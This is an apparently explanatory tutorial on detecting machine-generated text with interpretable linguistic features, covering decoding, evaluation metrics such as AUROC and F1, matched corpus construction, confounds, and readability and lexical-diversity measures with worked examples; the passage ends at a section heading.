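# Telling machine-generated text from human writing with interpretable linguistic features

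## Detection as a classification problem

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from large amounts of text and writes by predicting the next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on LLMs, and their output now appears in student essays and news articles. Detection means trying to tell, from the words alone, whether an LLM wrote a text (machine text) or a person did (human text). Wu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) report in *A Survey on LLM-Generated Text Detection* that unaided readers do only slightly better than chance.

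Some detectors work by measuring linguistic features, which are named, countable properties of a text such as its average sentence length, share of nouns or variety of vocabulary. These detectors are appealing because someone who doubts a verdict can look up which measurements produced it.

### How an LLM leaves countable traces

An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A decoding method picks one token, the program appends it to the text, and the process repeats. The token at step t is chosen from the distribution P(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1}, x), where x is the prompt and y_1 to y_{t−1} are the tokens generated so far.

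How a program picks each token affects the text it produces. After "The meeting starts at", a model might give "nine" a probability of 0.30, "ten" 0.25 and "noon" 0.10, and spread the remaining 0.35 over thousands of other tokens, many of them absurd. Greedy decoding always takes "nine". Top-k sampling draws at random from the k most likely tokens. Nucleus sampling, also known as top-p, draws from the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a set total, such as 0.9. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced nucleus sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* after finding that always maximising probability works badly for open-ended writing and that the far tail of the distribution is unreliable. Cutting off the tail also excludes unusual words that a person might have chosen, and over a few hundred words the difference can show up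 in counts of rare and repeated words.

Instruction tuning appears to change how a model writes. A base model continues text, and instruction tuning trains it further to answer questions and follow requests. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, gave six models roughly the first 500 words of thousands of human texts, asked for 500 more in the same style, and compared the result with what the human author wrote next. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of 2024, used present participial clauses at 5.3 times the human rate. One of its sentences has two: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." The base versions of Meta's Llama 3 stayed fairly close to human rates and the instruction-tuned versions did not, which suggests that the tuning caused the difference more than the original training text did.

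These habits change between generations of models. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compares opening paragraphs from the New York Times with paragraphs that LLMs wrote from the same headlines, using base models from 2023 and newer, instruction-tuned models. The newspaper's prose hardly changed between 2023 and 2025, but the newer models used a narrower range of grammatical constructions than the older ones, and a much narrower range of fine-grained word classes. The 2023 models had used a wider range of word classes than the journalists, while the newer models used a narrower one. This is a problem for anyone building a detector, because a feature that
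 suggested machine text in one generation suggested human text in the next. The newer models also received a different kind of prompt, so tuning may not explain the whole difference between the generations.

### Examples, measurements, a score and a cut-off

Wu and colleagues define a detector as a function D(x) that equals 1 if an LLM generated the text x and 0 if a person wrote it. That makes detection a two-class classification problem. (It also leaves no value for an essay that a student drafted and a chatbot polished.)

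Building a classifier starts with labelled examples, which are texts known to be human-written or machine-generated. Software turns each text into a row of measurements, and a learning algorithm searches for a way to combine them that separates the two classes. The classifier then gives any new text a score, often between 0 and 1, with a higher score meaning a closer resemblance to the machine examples. Comparing the score with a cut-off determines whether the text is labelled human or machine.

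Lowering the cut-off makes a detector flag more machine text, but also wrongly flag more human text. Fröhling and Zubiaga (2021), in *Feature-based detection of automated language models*, consider these false positives especially serious. An automatic filter on a comment site could silence every human author who writes in a style typical of language models.

### Three kinds of evidence

Detectors differ mainly in which measurements make up that row. With linguistic features, each measurement is a named property of the text. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues, 2026) uses 284 such features, from counts of parts of speech and named entities to measures of vocabulary and emotional tone.

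A vector-based detector uses learned features instead of named ones. A neural network converts the text into a long list of numbers, none of which individually corresponds to anything a reader could check in the text. Training adjusts the network until the lists for human and machine texts form separate groups. The usual example is RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model that researchers train further on labelled human and machine texts.

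The remaining kind of evidence is the probability that a language model gives to each word. If LLMs favour likely words, a text full of them may be machine-generated. Tang, Chuang and Hu (2023), in *The Science of Detecting LLM-Generated Texts*, illustrate this with GLTR, a tool that colours a word green if it was among the model's ten most likely choices at that point, yellow if it was in the top 100, red if in the top 1,000 and purple otherwise. Perplexity condenses the same information into one figure. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a text in which every token had a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20. Low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text. The method works best with probabilities from the model that wrote the text, which companies often keep private.

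The categories overlap slightly. *Detection of AI-generated Essays in Writing Assessments* (2023) places probability-based detectors in a middle ground, since a builder can add perplexity to an ordinary classifier as another feature. Perplexity is a named feature, but nobody can verify its value by reading the text. Watermarking is a separate approach in which the model's developer embeds a hidden statistical pattern as the model writes, for instance by making it favor a secret list of tokens, and later tests for that pattern.

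### What "interpretable" means

The word "interpretable" covers two properties that people often conflate. Input measurements are interpretable if each one means something, and a decision rule is interpretable if a person can see how it turns those measurements into a score.

A detector can have interpretable features without an interpretable decision rule, and vice versa. Fröhling and Zubiaga fed named features into a neural network, so their inputs are readable but their rule is not. A weighted sum of RoBERTa's numbers would have a readable rule, but the numbers themselves would have no clear meaning. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, argue from experience with deployed systems that even a plain regression becomes hard or impossible to understand when its features are obscure. They add that different users need different features. For example,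 a count of adverbial clause modifiers may be useful to a linguist but meaningless to a student facing a misconduct hearing.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) provides the standard terms for describing how interpretable a decision rule is. A model is simulatable if a person could work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Lipton also defines algorithmic transparency, which concerns the training procedure. El Attar and colleagues' classifier is linear, so it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. It has 284 features, too many for a person to hold all their weights in mind at once, so it is at best decomposable.

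Lipton also warns against reading weights too confidently. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age. Text features have the same problem. A readability formula uses sentence length to score reading difficulty, so it overlaps heavily with average sentence length, and adding either feature to a model can shrink or even reverse the weight on the other.

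In detection, a classifier is interpretable if its inputs are easy to understand and a reader can inspect how it uses each one. Neither property makes its classifications correct, so its accuracy still has to be measured.

### Measuring performance

Suppose a detector flags 90 of 100 machine texts and 5 of 100 human texts. Most figures that researchers publish come from four counts: 90 machine texts caught, 10 missed, 5 human texts wrongly flagged and 95 correctly passed.

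| Measure | What it is | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of flagged texts that really are machine text | 90 / (90 + 5) | 0.947 |
| Recall | share of machine texts that the detector flags | 90 / 100 | 0.90 |
| False negative rate (FNR) | share of machine texts that pass as human | 10 / 100 | 0.10 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | share of human texts wrongly flagged | 5 / 100 | 0.05 |
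| F1, machine class | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.947 × 0.90 / (0.947 + 0.90) | 0.923 |
| F1, human class | the same, with precision 95/105 and recall 95/100 | 2 × 0.905 × 0.95 / (0.905 + 0.95) | 0.927 |
| Macro F1 | average of the two F1 values | (0.923 + 0.927) / 2 | 0.925 |

The harmonic mean sits closer to the lower of its two inputs, so a detector cannot buy a good F1 by flagging everything.

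The false positive rate (FPR), the share of human texts flagged as machine-generated, matters most to a person under suspicion. Reinhart and colleagues' classifier passed 4.2% of machine texts as human and had an FPR of 9.8%. If that FPR held in a classroom, the classifier would wrongly flag about three of 30 essays that students had written themselves.

Precision and F1 depend on the proportion of human and machine texts as well as on the detector. If the worked example had 1,900 human texts instead of 100, with the same error rates, the detector would flag 95 human texts along with the 90 machine texts. Precision would fall to 0.486 and macro F1 to 0.80.

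AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on the mix of machine and human texts or on the cut-off. It is the share of all possible pairs of one machine text and one human text in which the machine text has the higher score, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Computing it requires the scores themselves, not just the four counts above.

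AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay high while a fixed cut-off misclassifies texts. For example, if three human texts score 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 and three machine texts score 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, a cut-off of 0.5 classifies all six correctly. In a more formal genre, all the scores might rise, to 0.40, 0.55 and 0.60 for the human texts and 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 for the machine texts. AUROC is still 1 because every machine text outscores every human text, but the same cut-off now flags two of the three human texts as machine-generated.

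Fröhling and Zubiaga trained a detector on text from the largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and tested it on text from the smallest, with equal numbers of human and machine texts. AUROC was 0.937, but accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, was only 0.740. A detector trained on the smallest version's own output had an AUROC of 0.964 and an accuracy of 0.897. The first detector still ranked the texts fairly well, but its cut-off no longer suited them. A better cut-off would help, but choosing one requires labelled texts from the new situation, which users of a detector seldom have.

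El Attar and colleagues report a wider gap. On combinations of genre and model family that were both absent from training, their classifier averaged an AUROC of 0.951 and a macro F1 of 0.602. They explain that scores can shift relative to the decision boundary, as in the example above, but that is probably only part of the cause. Average recall over the two classes was 0.808, and with equal numbers of human and machine texts, the macro F1 would have to be higher than 0.602. The uneven mix of texts must therefore account for much of the drop.

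Sometimes a detector also ranks texts in the wrong order. When Fröhling and Zubiaga trained a classifier on GPT-2 text sampled from the full distribution and tested it on text from top-k sampling, AUROC dropped to 0.302. In most pairs of one human and one machine text, the classifier rated the human text as more machine-like. Moving the cut-off cannot fix this because it does not change the ranking.

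### Where the method comes from

People classified texts by counting features before LLMs existed. Researchers have long used stylometry, the measurement of writing style, to attribute disputed texts to authors, and Fröhling and Zubiaga place their detector in that tradition. Readability formulas provided other measurements. In 1975, J. Peter Kincaid and colleagues derived a well-known set of these formulas for enlisted personnel in the US Navy.

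The large-scale use of grammatical features began with the linguist Douglas Biber's 1988 study of register, meaning a variety of language tied to a situation, such as news or academic prose. Biber counted dozens of lexical and grammatical features across many kinds of speech and writing and looked for groups of features, called dimensions, that rise and fall together. Reinhart and colleagues took their 66 features from this work. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) uses Biber's dimensions to measure how far an LLM's style departs from human style. It scales the gap by the ordinary variation between two consecutive passages of human text, a useful precaution because human authors vary too.

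Wu and colleagues trace feature-based detection to a 2001 study by Corston-Oliver, Gamon and Brockett, who used the branching of parse trees, the density of function words and the length of constituents to recognise machine translation. Twenty years later, Fröhling and Zubiaga applied the approach to GPT-2, GPT-3 and the news generator Grover. They designed features to detect known flaws of generated text, such as repetitiveness and drifting topics. They presented their detector as an inexpensive "first line-of-defense" that runs without a large language model. When it was trained and tested on text from the same source, its accuracy ranged from 0.927 for the smallest GPT-2 with top-k sampling down to 0.692 for Grover.

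### The procedure in order

Tang and colleagues divide detection into acquiring data, selecting features and fitting a classification model. A detector needs several more steps if people may have to defend its classifications.

1. Collect human and machine texts that match in genre, topic and length, and hold some back for testing.
2. Compute the same linguistic features for every text. Take any averages used to fill gaps from the training texts alone, so that nothing leaks from the test set.
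3. Fit the classifier on the training texts and choose the cut-off on a separate validation set, with a tolerable FPR in mind.
4. Rank the features by how much the classifier's performance depends on them.
5. Test on genres, models and prompts that the training texts did not include, and report the error rates at the fixed cut-off alongside AUROC.
6. Run a vector-based detector on the same texts, to learn what readability costs in accuracy.
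7. Score the texts of unknown origin.

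## Collecting comparable human and machine texts

A classifier learns whatever differences separate its human and machine training texts, and training does not show which of those differences come from authorship. If the human texts are film reviews and the machine texts are essays on climate policy, the share of first-person pronouns will separate them well, but the detector will then flag people's essays on climate policy as machine-generated. Differences in length, layout and date can mislead in the same way.

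Such a difference is a confound, which *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues, 2026) treats as a measurement problem. A high score shows that a classifier separates the labels in one dataset, possibly because of topic, genre, prompt style, length or collection method. Interpretable features make a confound easier to notice but don't remove it.

### Pairing texts by subject

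Researchers usually make the texts comparable by pairing each human text with a machine text on the same subject and in the same genre. *MAGE* (2023) presents a widely used benchmark of this type. It combines human texts from ten existing datasets, about 1,000 from most of them, with counterparts written by 27 LLMs. The human texts include Reddit arguments, Yelp reviews, BBC news stories and Wikipedia paragraphs.

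Researchers prompt a model for a counterpart to a human text in two main ways. A continuation prompt gives the model the opening of the human text, 30 words in MAGE, and asks it to continue. A topic prompt gives only a title, headline or question. For a BBC story about a photographer's complaint against Taylor Swift, MAGE's "topical" prompt supplies the headline and asks for a news article. Its "specified" prompt adds that the article is for BBC News.

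Having a model continue the opening of a human text keeps the two texts similar, since 30 words are enough to show the subject, tense, formality and point of view. It also works with base models, which don't reliably follow instructions. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, object that the opening already contains the linguistic patterns of the register, so the model only has to continue them. Their own prompts describe a situation, such as an online forum where members write stories from one another's suggestions, and the model has to infer how people write there.

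The choice depends on the purpose of the comparison. A student who hands in machine text has probably given a chatbot the assignment, not the first 30 words of somebody else's essay. If the chatbot then writes too formally for the genre, a detector can fairly use that as evidence. A linguist who wants to know how a model departs from a human writer with the same starting point needs the closer match that continuation provides. Because the 30 borrowed words are human text, they have to be removed from both texts before measurement. Reinhart and colleagues compared only what came after the shared opening.

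MAGE uses topical and specified prompts only with OpenAI's models, so a difference between prompts can be mistaken for a difference between companies' models. El Attar and colleagues kept only the continuation texts to hold the type of prompt constant. Their main results are therefore less informative about the texts people get by asking a model to write on a topic.

### How many models and prompts

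A corpus with one model and one genre tends to make machine text look more distinctive than it is. MAGE compared the distributions of named entities, parts of speech and grammatical constituents in human and machine texts. The differences were clear within a single genre and with a single model, where mentions of dates and ordinal numbers could serve as shortcuts for telling the texts apart. Pooling all the genres and models largely removed the differences.

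A dataset can include many models but little variety. MAGE's 27 models, all from 2023 or earlier, include nine versions of Meta's OPT, five of Google's FLAN-T5 and four of LLaMA. El Attar and colleagues added Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-4-Scout and GLM-5.2. Because writing patterns change between model generations, a few models that people use now are probably more useful to a builder than many sizes of an old one.

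Each extra model also adds more machine texts. MAGE generated 26,235 machine texts from 1,000 Yelp reviews. To restore some balance, it added more human reviews, for a total of 37,706, but the added reviews have no matching machine texts. The balance also varies by source. The training set has 32,321 human and 21,048 machine texts for Yelp, but 4,461 human and 21,130 machine texts for Reddit arguments. A classifier can therefore do better than chance by recognising Yelp reviews and labelling them human.

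### Length and date

MAGE does not control for length, and its machine texts average 280 words against 232 for the human ones. Many other features depend on length, so this difference matters even when length itself is not used as a feature. In one corpus that Pudasaini and colleagues measured, human texts average 132 punctuation marks, 36% more than the 97 in machine texts. The human texts are also longer, and dividing by the average word counts reduces the gap to 13%.

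One way to match text lengths is to specify a length in the prompt. In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) included the human text's character count in many of their prompts, but model outputs match requested lengths only loosely. Nieth and colleagues instead cut both human and machine texts to at most 400 tokens, plus up to 40 more to reach the end of a sentence. Cutting gives a much closer match, but it discards endings, where models' tendency to summarize may be most visible.

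Anything published under a person's name since ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022 may contain machine text, which would give a classifier wrong labels to learn from. Nieth and colleagues therefore used only human texts from before that date. But MAGE acknowledges that LLMs may have trained on the public datasets that supply the human texts, so detection may work differently on new writing. Age can also become a confound if the machine texts discuss newer subjects. Basing the prompts on the old texts limits this problem.

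### Keeping partners in the same split

When builders divide a corpus into training, validation and test sets, they can easily make the mistake of assigning each text separately, which can split a human text from its machine versions. If 70% of the texts are randomly assigned to training and the rest are held back, a human text and one machine version of it will be separated with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. If a human text has 27 machine versions, a random split will almost certainly put some of these 28 texts in training and hold back others.

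If a human text and its machine version are split between the training and test sets, the detector's score will be too high, because the two share names, facts and sometimes whole phrases. This especially affects vector-based detectors, which can pick up individual words, but counts of named entities or rare words also partly reflect the topic. The solution is to give each human text an identifier, split the data by identifier, and keep every machine version in the same set as its original.

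### A corpus with seven models and six prompting strategies

Xia and colleagues designed their corpus to vary the model, the prompt and the genre separately. They sampled 3,000 human texts from each of four sources: abstracts from arXiv (an online archive of research papers), Amazon product reviews, CNN and Daily Mail news articles, and answers to factual questions. Abstracts and news articles had to be at least 1,000 characters long and reviews at least 350. They took the longest texts available from the answers, which came from a smaller dataset.

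Seven open-weight models then generated a counterpart to each of the 12,000 human texts with each of six prompting strategies, producing 504,000 machine texts. The models were Mistral Large, Llama 3.3, a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, Solar, and three sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Strategy | What the model receives | Does the prompt state a length? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | a title, news highlights, a product or a question | yes |
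| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | the same, plus "let's think step by step" | yes |
| One-shot chain-of-thought | a human text broken into steps, then the new subject | only for news |
| Three-shot | three human texts from the same source, then the new subject | no |
| Style | one human text to imitate, then the new subject | no |
| Self-refine | the zero-shot prompt, then up to three rounds of self-criticism | yes, for the first draft |

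They split each source 50:17:33 into training, validation and test sets. Each experiment uses one model, one strategy and one source, so it compares 3,000 human texts with 3,000 machine texts on the same subjects, which is a much cleaner comparison than a pooled corpus allows.

The human and machine texts still aren't perfectly matched in length. One human review of a television antenna is 859 characters long. Llama's zero-shot version has fewer than 300, although the prompt stated the length, and its three-shot version has about 1,200. The dates of the human texts are also a weak point. The worked example in the one-shot prompts for abstracts is a human-written abstract about using LLMs as judges, and that subject suggests it is recent enough that a chatbot could have been used to write it.

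### What cleaning removes

Raw chatbot output contains many obvious signs of its origin, and Xia and colleagues removed as many as they could. They deleted stock openings such as "Certainly!" and "Sure!", section titles, bullet points and numbered lists. They also deleted placeholders such as "[your name]", review ratings, character counts, notes about how the model had produced the text, asterisks, hash symbols and DeepSeek's visible reasoning. They cleaned the human texts by removing duplicates, web and e-mail addresses, emojis, article dates, repeated spaces and anything not in English.

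Without these cleaning rules, a classifier could score well by counting asterisks, and it would fail once someone deleted them. But chatbots do tend to produce headings, lists and cheerful openings. An essay containing "[insert name]" gives a teacher excellent evidence that a detector trained on cleaned text cannot use. Whether to clean the training text therefore depends on whether the suspect texts will still contain such traces. Where that is uncertain, a builder can train one classifier on raw text and another on cleaned text, then compare their performance to see how much detection depends on formatting.

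Cleaning can also introduce new traces. Llama's three-shot antenna review includes a list of pros and cons, and without its bullets the list runs together as "Easy setup Excellent picture quality Good range" and so on. Software that splits text into sentences may read the whole list as one 25-word sentence, which would distort sentence length and the share of nouns. Cleaning the human and machine texts by different rules can also introduce traces. Xia and colleagues list punctuation normalisation only for the human texts. If curly quotation marks become straight in one set and not in the other, a classifier can use them to tell the sets apart. Running the same script over both sets avoids this.

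Prompting can keep some unwanted text out of the machine samples. Nieth and colleagues wrote the opening of each model's reply themselves, "Certainly, here is my answer:", so that the model's own text would start without pleasantries.

### Two competition corpora compared

Researchers train many detectors on data from shared tasks, competitions where organisers release labelled texts and teams submit systems. Two 2025 tasks, known as PAN and COLING after the events that hosted them, differ greatly in what counts as human writing.

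According to *Unibuc* (2026), which describes one team's entry, the PAN corpus contains essays, news and fiction, with 9,101 human and 14,606 machine texts for training. Fiction is the largest genre in both classes. Pudasaini and colleagues trace much of the human text to fiction from sources such as Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly out-of-copyright books, and to collections whose writers were told to disguise their style. The organisers' *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) adds that participants in a partner competition supplied altered machine texts meant to defeat the detectors. A classifier trained on PAN may therefore learn to distinguish old prose from new, or deliberately odd prose from fluent prose.

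COLING's human texts are more ordinary, with large shares from Wikipedia, Reddit, arXiv and the instruction site WikiHow. In *GenAI Content Detection Task 1*, Wang, Shelmanov and colleagues (2025) merged three existing datasets, including MAGE, removed repeated texts and split the rest at random. The training set has 228,922 human and 381,845 machine texts.

The balance between the classes varies widely from source to source. The student essays comprise 2,162 human and 40,973 machine texts, which makes them 95% machine text. A classifier trained on them could learn to label essays as machine-generated, even those that students wrote themselves. One set of Reddit answers has more human texts (34,329) than machine texts (11,680), and four small sources contain no machine text. For an intermediate test during the competition, Wang and colleagues took all the human texts from one collection and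 all the machine texts from another, so any difference between the collections could be mistaken for a difference between people and LLMs.

Pudasaini and colleagues computed the average value of each feature in each corpus. The type-token ratio (TTR) in the last row is the number of different words divided by the total number of words.

| Average per text | PAN, human | PAN, machine | COLING, human | COLING, machine |
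|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 695 | 575 | 260 | 238 |
| Paragraphs | 26.4 | 17.9 | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| Standard deviation of sentence length, in words | 14.7 | 8.6 | 8.9 | 7.9 |
| Grammatical errors flagged by software | 14.1 | 6.4 | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| Pronouns, share of words | 0.124 | 0.084 | 0.074 | 0.071 |
| Modal verbs, share of words | 0.015 | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.014 |
| TTR | 0.555 | 0.590 | 0.626 | 0.608 |

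Pronouns look like a good sign of human authorship in PAN but are nearly useless in COLING. Modal verbs and TTR even point to human authorship in one corpus and machine authorship in the other. The PAN corpus alone would not reveal these differences, and detectors trained on it did much worse on COLING.

### Checks before training

The simplest check that the texts are comparable is to classify them by a feature that should not matter, such as word count. Word count alone should give an AUROC close to 0.5. If it gives 0.7, a full classifier can reach 0.7 without learning anything about style. An AUROC of 0.3 is just as bad, because reversing the rule turns it into 0.7. Paragraph count should be tested in the same way. In COLING, human texts have almost twice as many paragraphs as machine texts of similar length, and Pudasaini and colleagues later traced many of their detector's errors to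 this feature. Line breaks were stripped from the MAGE texts before the corpora were merged, so paragraph count in the merged corpus probably also reveals which dataset a text came from.

A single AUROC for word count can miss a difference in length between human and machine texts. If half the human texts have 50 words, the other half have 450, and every machine text has 250, the averages are equal and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. A decision tree would still separate the classes perfectly by applying two cut-offs. Plotting the two distributions, or fitting a small tree to word count alone, will reveal the difference.

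The next step is to check whether a text's source helps predict its label. Calling every COLING training text machine-generated would be right 62.5% of the time. Identifying each text's source and guessing that source's more common label would be right 67.9% of the time. This 5.4-point gain comes from differences in the mix of human and machine texts between sources, and requires no knowledge of how LLMs write. Drawing equal numbers of human and machine texts from each source removes the gain.

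Merged corpora also need checking for near-duplicates. Wang and colleagues removed repeated texts but acknowledge that they did not analyse how much their three datasets contain near-copies of each other's texts. Some overlap is likely, because at least two of the datasets include answers from the same Reddit forum for simple explanations. Wang and colleagues suggest training on each dataset and testing on the others to find out how similar the datasets are.

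Finally, comparing each feature's range with its definition before fitting a classifier can catch errors that fitting would not reveal. Pudasaini and colleagues define part-of-speech diversity as Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly a text's words are spread over the grammatical classes. They report averages of 2.3 for human texts in PAN and 12.0 for those in COLING. With k classes, entropy in bits cannot exceed log₂ k, so 50 classes allow at most 5.6, and a value of 12 would require at least 4,096 classes. The COLING figure is probably some other quantity, perhaps the number of different classes in a text.

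## Measuring readability and vocabulary

Once a builder has a matched corpus, they can reasonably start with readability formulas and vocabulary measures, because most of these need only counts of sentences, words and syllables, which anyone can check by hand. The results are easy to misread, though, because several of the measures change with the length of a text. The same machine-generated essays can therefore look less varied than human writing on one measure and more varied on another.

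### Readability formulas

A readability formula estimates how hard a text is to read from the length of its sentences and words. Rudolf Flesch published the best-known one, Flesch Reading Ease, in 1948:

Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Higher scores mean easier reading, and plain English usually scores 60 to 70. The Flesch-Kincaid grade, one of the Navy formulas of 1975, uses the same two averages but gives a US school grade, so higher scores mean harder reading:

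Grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Robert Gunning's fog index of 1952 also gives a grade. Instead of average syllables it uses the share of "complex" words, meaning words of three or more syllables:

Fog = 0.4 × [(words ÷ sentences) + 100 × (complex words ÷ words)]

The constants set the weight of each input. One extra syllable in every ten words lowers Reading Ease by 8.5 points, as much as adding 8.3 words to every sentence. In the Flesch-Kincaid grade, the same extra syllable has the effect of adding only three words to every sentence, so that formula is relatively more sensitive to sentence length. All three formulas do not account for meaning or word order, so scrambling the words inside each sentence would leave every score unchanged.

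### Measures of vocabulary

Lexical richness means how varied, rare and content-heavy a vocabulary is. These are the measures that detectors use most:

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Type-token ratio (TTR) | different words ÷ all words |
| Moving-average TTR (MATTR) | TTR of words 1–50, then 2–51, then 3–52 and so on, averaged |
| MTLD (measure of textual lexical diversity) | average number of words before the running TTR falls below 0.72 |
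| Hapax ratio | words that occur only once ÷ different words |
| Word entropy | −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each word's share of the text |
| Lexical density | content words (nouns, main verbs, adjectives, adverbs) ÷ all words |
| Compression ratio | size of the compressed file ÷ original size |

A higher value means a more varied vocabulary, except for lexical density, where it means fewer grammatical words such as "the" and "of".

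To compute MTLD, a program reads the text from the first word and updates the TTR after each word. When the TTR drops below 0.72, the program closes that segment and starts a new one at the next word. MTLD is the total number of words divided by the number of segments, which is the formula in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026). A 300-word text with four segments has an MTLD of 75. Leftover words at the end count as a fraction of a segment, and the standard version averages the results of a forward and a backward pass.

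Word entropy is highest when every word occurs once, and falls as a few words take up more of the text. The compression ratio is usually calculated with gzip, a file compressor that replaces repeated strings with short references to earlier copies. The ratio therefore reflects repeated phrases and formatting as well as repeated words.

All of these measures depend on what the software counts as a word. A program that compares spellings counts "come" and "came" as two words, while a program that first reduces each word to its dictionary form, or lemma, counts them as one.

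### Two invented passages

The two passages below, invented as illustrations, cover the same subject in exactly 50 words each. Neither represents human or machine writing in general.

> Plain: My bike broke last week. The chain had come off and I did not know how to put it back. My neighbour came out and showed me. You turn the bike over, push the chain on, and turn the pedals. It took her a minute. I felt a bit silly.

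> Formal: A bicycle chain can become detached for many reasons, including worn components and incorrect adjustment. Replacing it is a straightforward procedure. Invert the bicycle, position the chain over the front sprocket, and rotate the pedals carefully until each link engages. Regular maintenance considerably reduces the likelihood of similar problems recurring.

| Measure | Plain | Formal |
|---|---|---|
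| Words per sentence | 8.3 | 12.5 |
| Syllables per word | 1.10 | 2.02 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 105.3 | 23.3 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 0.6 | 13.1 |
| Gunning fog | 3.3 | 20.2 |
| Different words | 38 | 42 |
| TTR | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Hapax ratio | 29/38 = 0.76 | 37/42 = 0.88 |
| Word entropy, in bits | 5.11 | 5.25 |
| Lexical density | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| MTLD (estimate) | 58 | 88 |

The plain passage scores above 100 because Reading Ease is not capped there. Syllables per word account for 78 of the 82 points between the passages, and sentence length accounts for the other 4. Changing "bicycle" to "bike" in both places would raise the formal passage's score by 6.8 points.

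The fog index depends on how the software counts long words. A simple count finds 19 words of three or more syllables in the formal passage. A common version of Gunning's rules ignores endings such as "-es" and "-ing" and leaves out compounds, which removes six of those words, including "engages" and "straightforward". The index then drops from 20.2 to 15.4, almost five school grades. Lee and Lee (2023) complain in *LFTK* that studies implement even average words per sentence differently. A detector should therefore compute its features with the same version of the same program in training and in use.

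The formal passage also has a more varied vocabulary on every measure, partly because the plain passage tells a story about people and so repeats "my", "I" and "it". A classifier could treat this difference between a story and a set of instructions as a difference between authors.

### Why TTR falls as a text grows

Writers have to reuse "the", "and" and the words for their topic, so new words appear less often as a text gets longer. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) describes this with Heaps' law: V(N) ≈ K × N^β, where V is the number of different words, N is the total number of words, and K and β are constants fitted to the text. Dividing by N gives a TTR of about K × N^(β−1), which falls with length whenever β is below 1. If K is 2.5 and β is 0.75, values chosen here for illustration, the TTR falls from 0.79 at 100 words to 0.56 at 400 and 0.40 at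 1,600, even though the writer's habits haven't changed.

In 1,783 student essays that Lee and Lee analysed, the number of different words correlated with the grade at 0.83 and TTR at −0.45. Better essays were longer, so they had a greater number of different words but a lower TTR.

MATTR corrects for length by computing the ratio over the same number of words each time. MTLD does so by measuring how long the text can run before repetition builds up. Root TTR, which divides the number of different words by the square root of the total, is a weaker correction. With the constants above, it rises from 7.9 at 100 words to 11.2 at 400, so it overcorrects. Word entropy, the hapax ratio and the compression ratio also change with length. The highest possible entropy is 5.6 bits for 50 words and 8.6 bits for 400. Lexical density and the readability formulas have no such built-in trend, but they are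 noisier in short texts. The simplest precaution is to cut every text to the same length before measuring, if the texts are long enough.

No correction works for very short texts. The TTR never falls below 0.72 in either bicycle passage, so neither completes an MTLD segment, and the MTLD figures in the table are extrapolated from a partial one. If the formal passage had repeated one more word, its estimate would have dropped from 88 to 78. MATTR with a 50-word window is no better, because a 50-word text contains only one window, so its MATTR equals its TTR.

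Short texts distort compression ratios because gzip adds 18 bytes to every file. That is more than a fifth of the size of a typical 14-word text, so a very short text may even grow when compressed. Pudasaini and colleagues found that short texts caused many of their detector's mistakes on COLING. The most common length was 14 words among the machine texts it missed and 34 among the human texts it wrongly flagged. The missed texts had an average compression ratio of 0.724 but a median of 0.557, a gap that a minority of very short texts could produce. Pudasaini and colleagues recommend setting a minimum length.

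### Tools and near-duplicate scores

Free software computes hundreds of these features. *Readability Measures and Automatic Text Simplification* (Cardon and Doğruöz, 2025) describes two of the standard programs, TAALED and TAALES. TAALED has 38 features for lexical diversity, including MTLD and several kinds of TTR. TAALES has 484 features for lexical sophistication, many of which measure how common a text's words are in reference collections such as the British National Corpus. Other TAALES features use ratings of how concrete a word is or the age at which people learn it. Lee and Lee's LFTK has 220 features, 155 of them derived from 65 basic counts. The Python package elfen also extracts features from several areas.

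Many of these features repeat one another. Reading Ease and the Flesch-Kincaid grade are both weighted sums of words per sentence and syllables per word, so neither score adds information to a linear classifier that already has those two averages. Other formulas measure word length differently. SMOG counts words of three or more syllables, while the Coleman-Liau index counts letters. On 4,724 texts with difficulty scores, Lee and Lee found that Coleman-Liau had a correlation of 0.716 with difficulty, the same as characters per word. Syllables per word alone had a correlation of 0.709, compared with 0.544 for the Flesch-Kincaid grade.

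Cardon and Doğruöz computed more than 1,000 features and eight traditional readability formulas on simplified English texts. The measures mostly correlated with others of the same type, and none had a correlation above 0.30 with readers' ratings of simplicity. A classifier can still use a low Reading Ease score, but an explanation of the result should say that the text has long words or long sentences, since the score is weak evidence that readers would struggle.

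### Machine text scores as harder to read

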